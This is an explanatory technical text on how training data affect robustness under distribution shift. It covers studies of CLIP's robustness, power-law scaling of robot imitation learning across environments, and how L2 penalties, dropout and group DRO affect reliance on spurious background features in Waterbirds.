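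Accuracy under real shifts does not always rise linearly with ordinary accuracy. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse under shift.

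Random subsets of ImageNet also cannot show the effect of datasets far larger than ImageNet. Taori and colleagues had mixed evidence on this. On shifts such as ImageNetV2, a model trained on a billion Instagram images had a ρ of 1.5 points, while two models trained on the same 300 million images from Google had 1.1 and −0.23. A model trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 did better than all three, with 2.1.

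### Five possible causes of CLIP's robustness

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart. They ruled out size based on the experiments with random subsets.

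To test whether language makes image models more robust, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr, and called the result ImageNet-Captions. They trained a CLIP model on the images with this text, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the same images with class labels. When accuracy on shifted test sets was plotted against accuracy on ImageNet, both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network made the captioned model more accurate but no more robust.

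A second experiment instead removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP does become robust. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This model reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the images and captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

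The experiments also did not support the other two explanations, text prompts and contrastive training. Across more than a hundred variations of the prompts, ρ rose only when accuracy fell, and by no more than it would if random guesses replaced some of the model's answers. Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet images showed little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. An experiment by Radford and colleagues also suggests that robustness depends on the data. They fitted a classifier with an L2 penalty to CLIP's image features, using ImageNet's training set. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly. The gains were mainly on images collected in the same way as ImageNet, such as those in ImageNetV2, while accuracy fell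 by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, a set of artworks and other renditions.

Fang and colleagues make the further claim that diversity is the decisive property of the data, but they did not vary diversity while holding everything else fixed. They compared ImageNet with YFCC and other web data, which differ in many ways.

### Mixing web sources

If diversity itself made models robust, combining several web sources should help. Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models on image-text pairs from Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo agency Shutterstock and two broad collections of web pages, with 5 to 15 million pairs from each source. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, a set of objects in unusual positions and settings. On ImageNetV2, models trained on any of the six sources fell on the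 same line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues then mixed Flickr images with images from LAION, one of the two web collections. Models trained on 7.5 million images from each had effective robustness between that of models trained on 15 million images from Flickr alone and from LAION alone. Doubling the mixture to 30 million images barely changed effective robustness, while changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's level to the other's. Mixing therefore diluted the better source for a given test, even though the mixture covered more kinds of image.

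These results count against the simple rule that more varied data makes models more robust. They fit the mathematical model, in which robustness depends on how the training data relate to a particular test. Perhaps Shutterstock helps with sketches because it contains many drawings. In that case the training set covers the test conditions, and the image model may not have learned a general rule for recognising objects in unfamiliar styles.

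### Removing the images most similar to the test

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched for test images in LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million captioned web images. LAION-400M contained near-copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches, while ImageNet's training set contained near-copies of 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified about 69% of the copied sketches and 35% of those with no close match.

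That difference might arise because unusual sketches are harder, so the researchers retrained CLIP without the similar images. They scored similarity in content and style by comparing the lists of numbers that an existing CLIP model produced for two images. Their procedure had three steps:

1. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and note the score.
2. Remove every web image that is more similar to the test image than that.
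3. Train a new CLIP model on what remains.

After this, the web data are no closer to the test than ImageNet is. The procedure started with a deduplicated version of LAION, about 200 million images, together with ImageNet's training images. For ImageNet-Sketch, it removed 8.3 million images, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The retrained model scored 68.3% on the standard ImageNet test. For a model with that score, the ImageNet line predicts only about 14% on the sketches, so the retrained model's effective robustness was still about 30 points. On ImageNet-R, removing 5.7 million images lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

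Near-copies thus explain only a small part of CLIP's robustness. But the procedure did not remove sketches as a category. If a test image showed a sketched dog, the procedure removed similar dog sketches from the training data but could leave sketches of cats and chairs.

### Removing all drawings and renditions

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed the whole style in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. An image counted as natural if it preserved fine texture, as photographs do, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most drawings and paintings. Using classifiers trained on these labels, they found that at least 6.4% of the data left after the 2023 pruning were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

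The researchers set the classifiers to accept an image only when they were very likely to be right, and obtained 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets. They then trained CLIP from scratch on three sets of 57 million images, with these average accuracies:

| Training images | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
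| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million natural images replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP was less than half as accurate on renditions when its training data contained none. The strict filter might also have made the natural images less varied in other ways, but this is unlikely to explain the drop, because swapping in renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point (second row).

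Training on more natural images did not solve the problem. With training sets of 4 to 57 million images, a model trained only on natural images was about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as a model trained on an equally large random sample of LAION. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same at larger scales, though their largest training set was about a seventh the size of OpenAI's.

Natural images did help indirectly, because a model trained on many of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings than a model trained on few. According to the paper's text, mixtures with one to three natural images per rendition gave the best overall results, but a figure caption reverses the ratio.

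The natural-only model kept its advantage on shifts between kinds of photograph. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an earlier network had misclassified, matched that of models trained on the full variety of LAION. Renditions in the training data therefore explain much of CLIP's success with drawings, but they do not explain why CLIP lost 6 points instead of 12 on ImageNetV2. Web photographs may cover more viewpoints, settings and cameras than ImageNet does. To test this, researchers would also have to remove photographs with those extra conditions from the training data, but according to the 2023 study, it is unclear how to define a category like "the kind of image in ImageNet-A".

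### New combinations of familiar things

After the 2023 pruning, CLIP could still have learned what sketches look like from sketches of cats, and what dogs look like from photographs. To recognise a sketched dog, it would then have to combine the two, which researchers call compositional generalisation. This would take more generalisation than memorising the test conditions, but less than coping with an entirely new style.

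Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested both abilities. They started from captioned images that were almost all photographs and covered every class. To these they added images from some of five other styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. They kept the total amount of data comparable and always tested on the same classes in the same style. For sketches, the results were:

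| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the tested sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes | 19.2% |
| The four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The four other styles and sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
| The four other styles and sketches of all classes, including the tested ones | 44.3% |

Adding other styles raised accuracy by more than 10 points, even though no sketches were added. Since the amount of data barely changed, this is better evidence for the effect of diversity itself than the comparison of ImageNet with YFCC. It also shows that training on varied styles can help a model with a style outside the training set. But accuracy remained 14 points below that of the model trained on sketches of the tested classes.

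Sketches of other classes did not help, and may have done slight harm. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If all the training sketches show certain classes, the model can learn to associate the sketch style with those classes and then choose one of them when given a sketch of something else. They therefore replaced these sketches with sketches of objects that were not possible answers in the test. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% without the other styles, and from 28.1% to 36.9% with them. The result fits their explanation, although the replacement sketches came from a different collection, which may have helped for other reasons.

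The models failed on doodles, which consist of a few rough lines, even after training on all the other styles. Kempf and colleagues found that the networks processed doodles largely separately from other images, so what they had learned from the other styles did not carry over. The researchers also trained ordinary classifiers, which became more robust with more styles but remained less robust than CLIP. Language supervision may therefore matter somewhat more than Fang and colleagues concluded.

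Combining objects seems easier for CLIP models than combining an object with a new style. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP models on finding the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph. For each model, they selected test cases whose objects had all appeared in its training data but never all together. The models did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones when searching for photographs, and slightly worse when searching for captions.

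The chance of success depended on how often each object had appeared in training. Wiedemer and colleagues summarised this with the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies,

f_avg = (f(o₁) · f(o₂) · … · f(oₙ))^(1/n).

If one object appears in a million training images and another in 100, the geometric mean of the two counts is 10,000, the same as for two objects that each appear in 10,000 images. The ordinary average of the first pair is about 500,000. Rare objects therefore limit performance, and adding more pictures of common objects does little to compensate. Wiedemer and colleagues recommend balancing how often different objects appear, which could improve generalisation without enlarging the dataset.

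This kind of combination is fairly undemanding. Each object in the photograph looks the way it did in training, whereas a sketched dog does not look like a photographed one. A search could also succeed by handling each object separately, without representing how the objects relate to one another. A scene with three objects counted as new even if every pair of them had appeared together.

### Whether any test is still out of distribution

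Researchers chose ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R as out-of-distribution tests because ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs. For CLIP, neither test is out of distribution in style. Effective robustness (ρ) compares accuracy on two test sets without accounting for the training data, so a model gets a high ρ whether it has learned a rule that works in any style or its training set covered both styles well.

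Checking for duplicates doesn't settle the matter either. Radford and colleagues looked for copies of test images in their training data and found a median overlap of 2.2% over 35 datasets, which rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. But their check could not detect different images in the same style. OpenAI has not released the data, so the later studies relied on public datasets such as LAION.

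Some tests remain out of distribution even for a model trained on 400 million images. Radford and colleagues found almost no images resembling MNIST's handwritten digits in CLIP's training data. CLIP read printed text well but classified only 88% of the MNIST digits correctly, fewer than a simple linear classifier trained on their raw pixels.

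## Robot demonstrations from many homes: how success in a new room grows with data

The web has no collection of recorded robot movements comparable to its collection of photographs, so researchers have to produce this data in a simulator or in the real world. Real demonstrations include real friction and lighting, but each one takes a person's time. Whether they can compete with simulation depends on how many demonstrations a robot needs and how many places they must come from.

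Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how success in a new room grows with data, using over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 trials on a real robot arm. People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper that carries a camera, so they did not have to bring a robot to each place. Most of the study concerns two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a bottle, tips it over a mug and puts it down on a red coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and places it on a mouse pad. Each policy learned a single task by imitation.

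### The fitted power laws

The researchers ran three series of experiments, with up to 32 objects in one environment, one object in up to 32 environments, or up to 32 environments that each had a different object. They recorded about 120 demonstrations for each object or environment and trained policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 of them. They then tested each policy in 40 trials with objects, environments or both that were not in its training data. A tester who did not know which policy was running gave up to 3 points for each step of the task, and the score is the share of available points that the policy earned.

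The shortfall E is 1 minus the score, so 0 is perfect. In all three series it fell roughly as a power law,

E = β · X^(−α),

where X is the number of objects, environments or environment–object pairs. Doubling X multiplies the shortfall by 2^(−α), whatever the starting point. The fits and the reductions they imply are:

| What grows | Pouring | Reduction per doubling | Mouse | Reduction per doubling |
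|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, one environment | 0.825 · X^(−0.703) | 39% | 0.826 · X^(−0.697) | 38% |
| Environments, one object | 1.180 · X^(−0.844) | 44% | 0.827 · X^(−0.466) | 28% |
| Environment–object pairs | 1.068 · X^(−0.579) | 33% | 1.263 · X^(−0.683) | 38% |

For example, the formula for pairs gives a shortfall in pouring of 0.14 with 32 pairs and 0.10 with 64. The points lie close to the fitted lines, but each line has only six. The formulas are also wrong at the low end, since they give a shortfall above 1 for a single pair, which is impossible.

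### More demonstrations in the same places

Lin and colleagues found no such law for the number of demonstrations, because extra ones soon stopped helping. With 32 pairs, doubling the demonstrations from about 56 to 112 per pair increased the shortfall from 0.08 to 0.13 in pouring and from 0.07 to 0.08 with the mouse. These small increases are probably due to chance. According to the fitted formulas, doubling the number of pairs should reduce the shortfall by 33% in pouring and 38% with the mouse.

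However, the previous doubling, from about 28 to 56 demonstrations per pair, halved the shortfall in both tasks. With 8 pairs, the same increase brought no gain. Lin and colleagues say the gains level off at about 400 demonstrations in total for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, and therefore recommend 50 per pair. They expect harder tasks to need more.

The number of pairs and the total number of demonstrations usually grew together in these experiments. Their raw scores also allow a comparison in which the total stays at roughly 900:

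| Environment–object pairs | Demonstrations per pair | Pouring score | Mouse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 112 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 16 | about 56 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 32 | about 28 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Spreading the same effort over more places raised the score considerably. This is stronger evidence for diversity than most of the image experiments provide, because the researchers controlled where every example came from. It also resembles the CoinRun result, where agents with equal training did better on new levels if that training covered more levels.

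Adding new objects helped less than adding new environments. With 120 demonstrations for each of four objects, pouring scored 0.36 when all four objects were in one environment and 0.46 when each was in a different one. The corresponding scores for the mouse task were 0.31 and 0.58. Once there were 16 environments, using four objects in each instead of one did not improve either task.

### Success in eight new environments

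Lin and colleagues also used 32 pairs, with 50 demonstrations per pair, for two further tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon. In eight new environments with new objects, the policies succeeded in 87.5% of trials with the towel and 90% with the charger. The success rates were 85% for pouring and 92.5% for the mouse task.

They conclude that a modest effort can produce a policy for one task that works in any environment with any object. Eight environments are too few to support a claim about any environment. The pouring policy succeeded in all five trials in four of these environments, but in only two of five trials in another.

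The recipe also relies on earlier data, because the policy's image network had already trained on a large collection of images before it saw a demonstration. When the researchers started the network from random weights instead, the pouring score dropped from 0.90 to 0.03. Demonstrations from 32 environments were enough to teach the pretrained network a task, but far too few to also teach a network to interpret images.

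### Training in up to 104 homes

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, tested a larger range of places with a vision-language-action model that controls a two-armed wheeled robot. For *π0.5* (2025), the researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations. Each version processed the same number of unique training samples, so the experiment varied the diversity of the data but not the amount. The robot then had to put dishes in a sink, put items in a drawer, put laundry in a basket and make a bed, all in mock homes that were not in the training data.

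Average performance generally improved with the number of training locations. The model trained on 104 locations performed about as well as a control model trained on data from the test homes, so by that measure, unfamiliarity with the home barely affected performance. But the standard comparison used only about 40 trials per model, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The robot was also still unreliable in some ways. For instance, it had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly while putting things away.

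The 104 homes supplied only part of the training data. All versions of the model had first trained on data from other robots, including arms fixed in place in many other homes. Without this earlier stage, the model did significantly worse, even when its training data included the test homes. So even the version with three locations had trained on data from other homes, and the experiment cannot show how well a model trained only on the 104 homes would do.

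Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the company's announcement of the model, gives success rates for a test in which the robot had to move a named object into a drawer or sink:

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without images and text from the web | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
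| Without fixed arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the test with unfamiliar objects used only the drawer. Within each column, removing the fixed arms' data lowered performance the most, although these arms are a different kind of robot from the one in the test. Removing the web data made a difference only for unfamiliar kinds of object, such as a funnel or safety goggles, which the web data may have covered even though the robot data did not. Leaving out a source removes both examples and variety, so these results are weaker evidence about diversity than the experiment with locations.

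### How well the laws have held up

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that controlled studies of this kind remain rare. One such study, *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026), trained policies to throw away rubbish and fetch drinks, and its results closely agree with those of Lin and colleagues. The shortfall fell as a power law in the number of training objects, with exponents of −0.76 and −0.72, so doubling the objects reduced it by about 40%.

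The same study questions whether a power law is the right curve. It also fitted a curve in which the shortfall levels off above zero, and reports that performance seemed to saturate. Lin and colleagues had considered such a curve but thought six data points were too few to fit it. The choice of curve hardly matters within the measured range but matters a great deal for predictions beyond it. Lin and colleagues' power law implies that a mouse score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, or about 60,000 demonstrations at 50 per pair. If the shortfall levels off above 0.01, no number of pairs would reach that score.

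Results from simulated kitchens suggest that the gains from adding training rooms can shrink quickly. *RoboCasa365* (2026) trained a model on 17 basic tasks and tested it in ten new kitchens. Success was 29.6% after training in 5 kitchens, 39.6% after 25 and 44.7% after 2,500. Going from 5 to 25 kitchens added only new styles of the same five layouts, yet it raised success about twice as much as going from 25 to 2,500. Over that second range, each doubling of kitchens reduced failures by only about 1%, far less than the laws for real demonstrations would suggest. Many of the remaining failures may have come from a lack of skill, which new kitchens would not correct.

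*Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026), another simulated study, reports that success in new rooms rose from 44.2% with two training rooms to 57.4% with eight. Failures therefore fell by about 13% with each doubling of the number of training rooms. The exponents seem to depend heavily on the task and method, so an engineer cannot apply them to a new task or method.

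Companies now collect far more data than the academic studies did. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) uses more than 100,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success rates kept rising as real robot data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. This is consistent with the plateau that Lin and colleagues found, because datasets that grow on this scale usually also cover more places and tasks.

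*Physical AI* also describes a blog post by the company Generalist AI, which trained models on over 270,000 hours of data. Prediction error after further training fell as a power law in the amount of data, but models with about a billion weights stopped improving, while those with seven billion or more continued to improve. However, prediction error does not reliably indicate how well a robot will perform. Lin and colleagues compared two ways of training their image network, and the one with the lower error on new demonstrations (0.0049 against 0.006) scored lower on the real robot (0.72 against 0.90).

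### Combining simulated and real demonstrations

Robots trained only in simulation can sometimes succeed in unfamiliar rooms. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) reports 91% success on single tasks such as sitting down and opening doors, both in new simulated homes and in six real environments. When simulation is not enough, engineers can train on both simulated and real data. In Wei and colleagues' pushing experiment, this nearly doubled success with 50 real demonstrations.

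*HyperSim* (2026) writes the usual training objective as

L = α · L_sim + (1 − α) · L_real,

where L_sim and L_real are the losses on simulated and real demonstrations. Here α is the probability that the training program draws its next example from the simulated set. With 2,000 simulated demonstrations and 50 real ones, drawing from the pooled data would give a real example only 2.4% of the time. Setting α to 0.5 makes each real demonstration appear 40 times as often as each simulated one. *HyperSim* sets α only slightly below 1, which leaves most of the training to simulation.

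*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) found that simulated data helped substantially even when they differed notably from reality. It also found that varied simulated scenes can help a policy in real scenes it has not encountered. Simulation could therefore supply variety that is expensive to collect in person.

It is less clear why mixing simulated and real data works. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) attributes most of the effect to a balance in how the network represents matching simulated and real situations. The representations must be similar enough for skills to carry over, but different enough for the network to tell simulation from reality. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that perfect rendering hurt until they labelled which simulator each example came from.

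### What was new in the tests

Lin and colleagues tested new places and new objects of a familiar kind, always with the same task and the same robot arm. *π0.5* added unfamiliar kinds of object, but its training data included all four household tasks and both types of robot. The results therefore do not show how many demonstrations a robot would need before it could do a task nobody had shown it, or how well a policy would transfer to a new type of robot. Physical Intelligence designed a later model, π0.7, to recombine learned skills for new tasks. The company's researchers describe only early signs of this ability, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

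Training in more places may not make a robot more precise either. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that breadth and precision are largely independent, so a policy can work in many kitchens and still be imprecise. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) questions whether more data will solve generalisation at all, arguing that policies trained on large datasets often succeed by interpolating between examples they have already seen. Its method builds in assumptions about how the surroundings constrain movement, and in many cases needs only one human demonstration, which the robot then adds to on its own.

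The pouring task shows how a policy could still learn a proxy from such a dataset. In every environment, the red coaster was about 10 cm to the right of the mug. A policy could learn to look for the coaster, or to put the bottle down 10 cm to the right of the mug. Both rules would get full marks in every training and test environment. As with the coin in CoinRun, moving the coaster in some of the demonstrations would fix this.

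## Waterbirds: weight decay and dropout when the background predicts the label

Moving the coaster in the pouring task, or the coin in CoinRun, requires new training examples. Weight decay and dropout don't, so they would be a convenient alternative if they also made a model rely less on a proxy. Researchers often test this on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background nearly always matches the type of bird.

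### The dataset and its rare groups

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake, and 95% of landbirds against a forest. The other 5% of each are distinguishing cases, because a network that classifies by background gets them wrong.

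Bird type and background together define four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. A model that used only the background would be right 95% of the time but have a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough examples of the rare combinations to measure accuracy reliably. The researchers calculate average accuracy by weighting the groups by their shares of the training set, so the average is an in-distribution figure. All four groups occur in training, so Waterbirds tests a change in how common they are rather than conditions that are new to the model.

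### A strong L2 penalty under two training objectives

Sagawa and colleagues started from a pretrained image network and trained it in two ways. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Group-robust training, or group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the loss of the worst group:

min_θ max_g E_g[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and E_g averages the loss ℓ over the training images in group g. The program keeps an importance score for each group, raises the score of groups with high loss, and scales each training step by the score of the image's group. This adds less than 5% to the running time. But the method requires a group label for every training image, so the engineers must already suspect that the network relies on the background.

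The researchers tried both objectives with an L2 coefficient of 0.0001, the usual value for this network, and with 1.0. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training | L2 coefficient | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0001 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 95.7 | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Group-robust | 0.0001 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Group-robust | 1.0 | 96.6 | 97.5 | 84.6 |

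The strong penalty lowered worst-group test accuracy by 39 points under ordinary training and raised it by 8 points under group-robust training. Average accuracy fell by less than 2 points in both cases, so anyone looking only at the average would have missed the difference.

With the weak penalty, the network fits every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It can do this by using the background for most images and memorising the exceptions, which does not help it classify new waterbirds on land. Group-robust training then has little left to correct because the training loss is close to zero in every group.

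With the strong penalty, the network can no longer fit every training image, and the training objective determines which ones it gets wrong. Under ordinary training, these are mostly the rare ones. A worst-group training accuracy of 35.7% means that 20 of 56 images are classified correctly, and the 36 errors reduce average training accuracy by only 0.75 points. Under group-robust training, the same errors would dominate the loss, so the network has to learn to classify waterbirds on land. The penalty also limits memorisation, so what the network learns about these birds generalises better to new images.

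Sagawa and colleagues write that group-robust training does no better than ordinary training unless regularisation is strong. This holds for CelebA but not for Waterbirds. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is the label and gender the proxy, both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% with the weak penalty. With a stronger penalty, ordinary training fell slightly to 37.8% and group-robust training rose to 86.7%. On Waterbirds, group-robust training was already 17 points ahead with the weak penalty.

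When the researchers used the strong penalty on Waterbirds, they also lowered the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00001 to keep training stable. The penalty coefficient was 10,000 times as large, but because of the lower learning rate, the weights shrank only about 100 times as fast per step. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) argues that large learning rates reduce reliance on proxies, so some of the drop from 60.0% to 21.3% may be due to the lower learning rate.

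Stopping training early had a similar effect. After a single pass through the Waterbirds training set, worst-group accuracy was 6.7% with ordinary training and 86.0% with group-robust training. This supports the explanation that the benefit comes from preventing a perfect fit to the training data, by whatever method.

An L2 penalty did not help in the researchers' language task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The proxy was words such as "never", which are common in contradictions. Penalties from 0.01 to 10 left worst-group accuracy unchanged or lowered it, whereas early stopping raised it from 66.4% to 77.7% under group-robust training. Although the language model used dropout throughout, when trained for longer it fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group, and its worst-group test accuracy stayed at about 66%.

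### Giving rare groups more weight

Even with the strong penalty and group-robust training, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, the best value they found, this term adds 0.27 to the loss for the smallest group, the 56 waterbirds on land, and about 0.03 for the largest. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

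A simpler method is to draw training images from all the groups equally often. After the researchers tuned the penalty and the stopping time for each method, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with equal sampling and 91.4% with group-robust training. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the rare groups more weight. In the language task, though, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training.

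Equal sampling also depends on regularisation. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that giving rare examples more weight fails when a network is large enough to fit all the training data, but that discarding examples from the common groups worked. They attribute the failure to an inductive bias towards memorising as few examples as possible. A network that relies on the background has to memorise only the exceptions, so it has little to memorise when exceptions are rare. Discarding common examples makes the exceptions a larger share of the training data.

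All these methods need group labels, but the labels do not have to be perfect. On CelebA, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group-robust training still achieved 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups.

### How an L2 penalty can favour the proxy

A model with two features shows why stronger decay can increase reliance on a proxy. The true feature x₁ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is y = x₁. The proxy x₂ equals 2x₁ in 98% of cases and −2x₁ in the other 2%. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and training minimises

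½E(y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)² + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²).

The averages needed are E[x₁²] = 1, E[x₂²] = 4 and E[x₁x₂] = 0.98 · 2 − 0.02 · 2 = 1.92. Because y = x₁, we also have E[yx₁] = 1 and E[yx₂] = 1.92. Setting the derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ to zero gives

(1 + λ)w₁ + 1.92w₂ = 1
1.92w₁ + (4 + λ)w₂ = 1.92

and the solution is

w₁ = (0.3136 + λ)/D, w₂ = 1.92λ/D, where D = λ² + 5λ + 0.3136.

If x₁ = 1 and the proxy is reversed, then x₂ = −2 and the prediction is

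w₁ − 2w₂ = (0.3136 − 2.84λ)/D.

The correct prediction for x₁ = 1 is always 1, but the model predicts:

| λ | w₁ | w₂ | Prediction, proxy agrees | Prediction, proxy reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.82 | −0.40 |

Without a penalty, the model does not use the proxy, even though the proxy is reversed in only 2% of cases. Once λ exceeds about 0.11, the prediction for reversed cases has the wrong sign. Classifying by sign would then be right in 98% of cases and wrong in every reversed one, much like the ordinary Waterbirds network with the strong penalty.

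This happens because the proxy is twice as large as the true feature and needs only half the weight to produce the same output. An output of 1 requires w₁² = 1 through the true feature but only w₂² = 0.25 through the proxy. As λ grows, the smaller penalty on the proxy outweighs the errors on the reversed cases. If only 1% of cases were reversed, the sign would already flip at λ ≈ 0.05.

With no reversed cases, any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit the data perfectly. Even a vanishingly small L2 penalty then selects the solution with the smallest w₁² + w₂². That solution is a multiple of (1, 2), which gives w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4. When the proxy is reversed in use, the prediction is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.60, which is wrong.

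In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse the same effect in linear regression with many features. They measure reliance on the proxy by keeping an example's proxy features, replacing its true features with those of an unrelated example, and calculating the covariance between the model's output and the original label. For a picture of a boat on blue water, this means replacing the boat with a truck and checking whether the output still leans towards "boat". In the two-feature example, the measure equals 1.92w₂, which is 0.10, 0.45 and 0.58 for the three penalties in the table.

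With no penalty and enough data to determine the weights, reliance on the proxy is zero on average. Some penalty often improves the ordinary test loss, because the labels in Bombari and Mondelli's model contain noise. But they prove that the λ with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where reliance on the proxy still rises with λ. An engineer who tunes weight decay on held-out data from the training source would therefore choose a value that makes the model rely somewhat on the proxy. The theorem covers linear regression, but experiments on coloured digits and CIFAR-10 suggest that the result holds more widely.

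### Dropout in the same example

Now apply dropout to the two input features, switching each off with probability p. With the usual rescaling, the noisy feature x̃_j still averages x_j, and its variance is x_j² · p/(1 − p). The expected squared error is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction, so

½E(y − w·x̃)² = ½E(y − w·x)² + ½ · p/(1 − p) · Σ_j w_j² E[x_j²].

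Wager, Wang and Liang derive this penalty for a wider class of models in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013). In linear regression, dropout amounts to an L2 penalty applied after scaling all features to the same size. This penalises a squared weight on the proxy four times as heavily as one on the true feature, which cancels the advantage the proxy had from its larger size.

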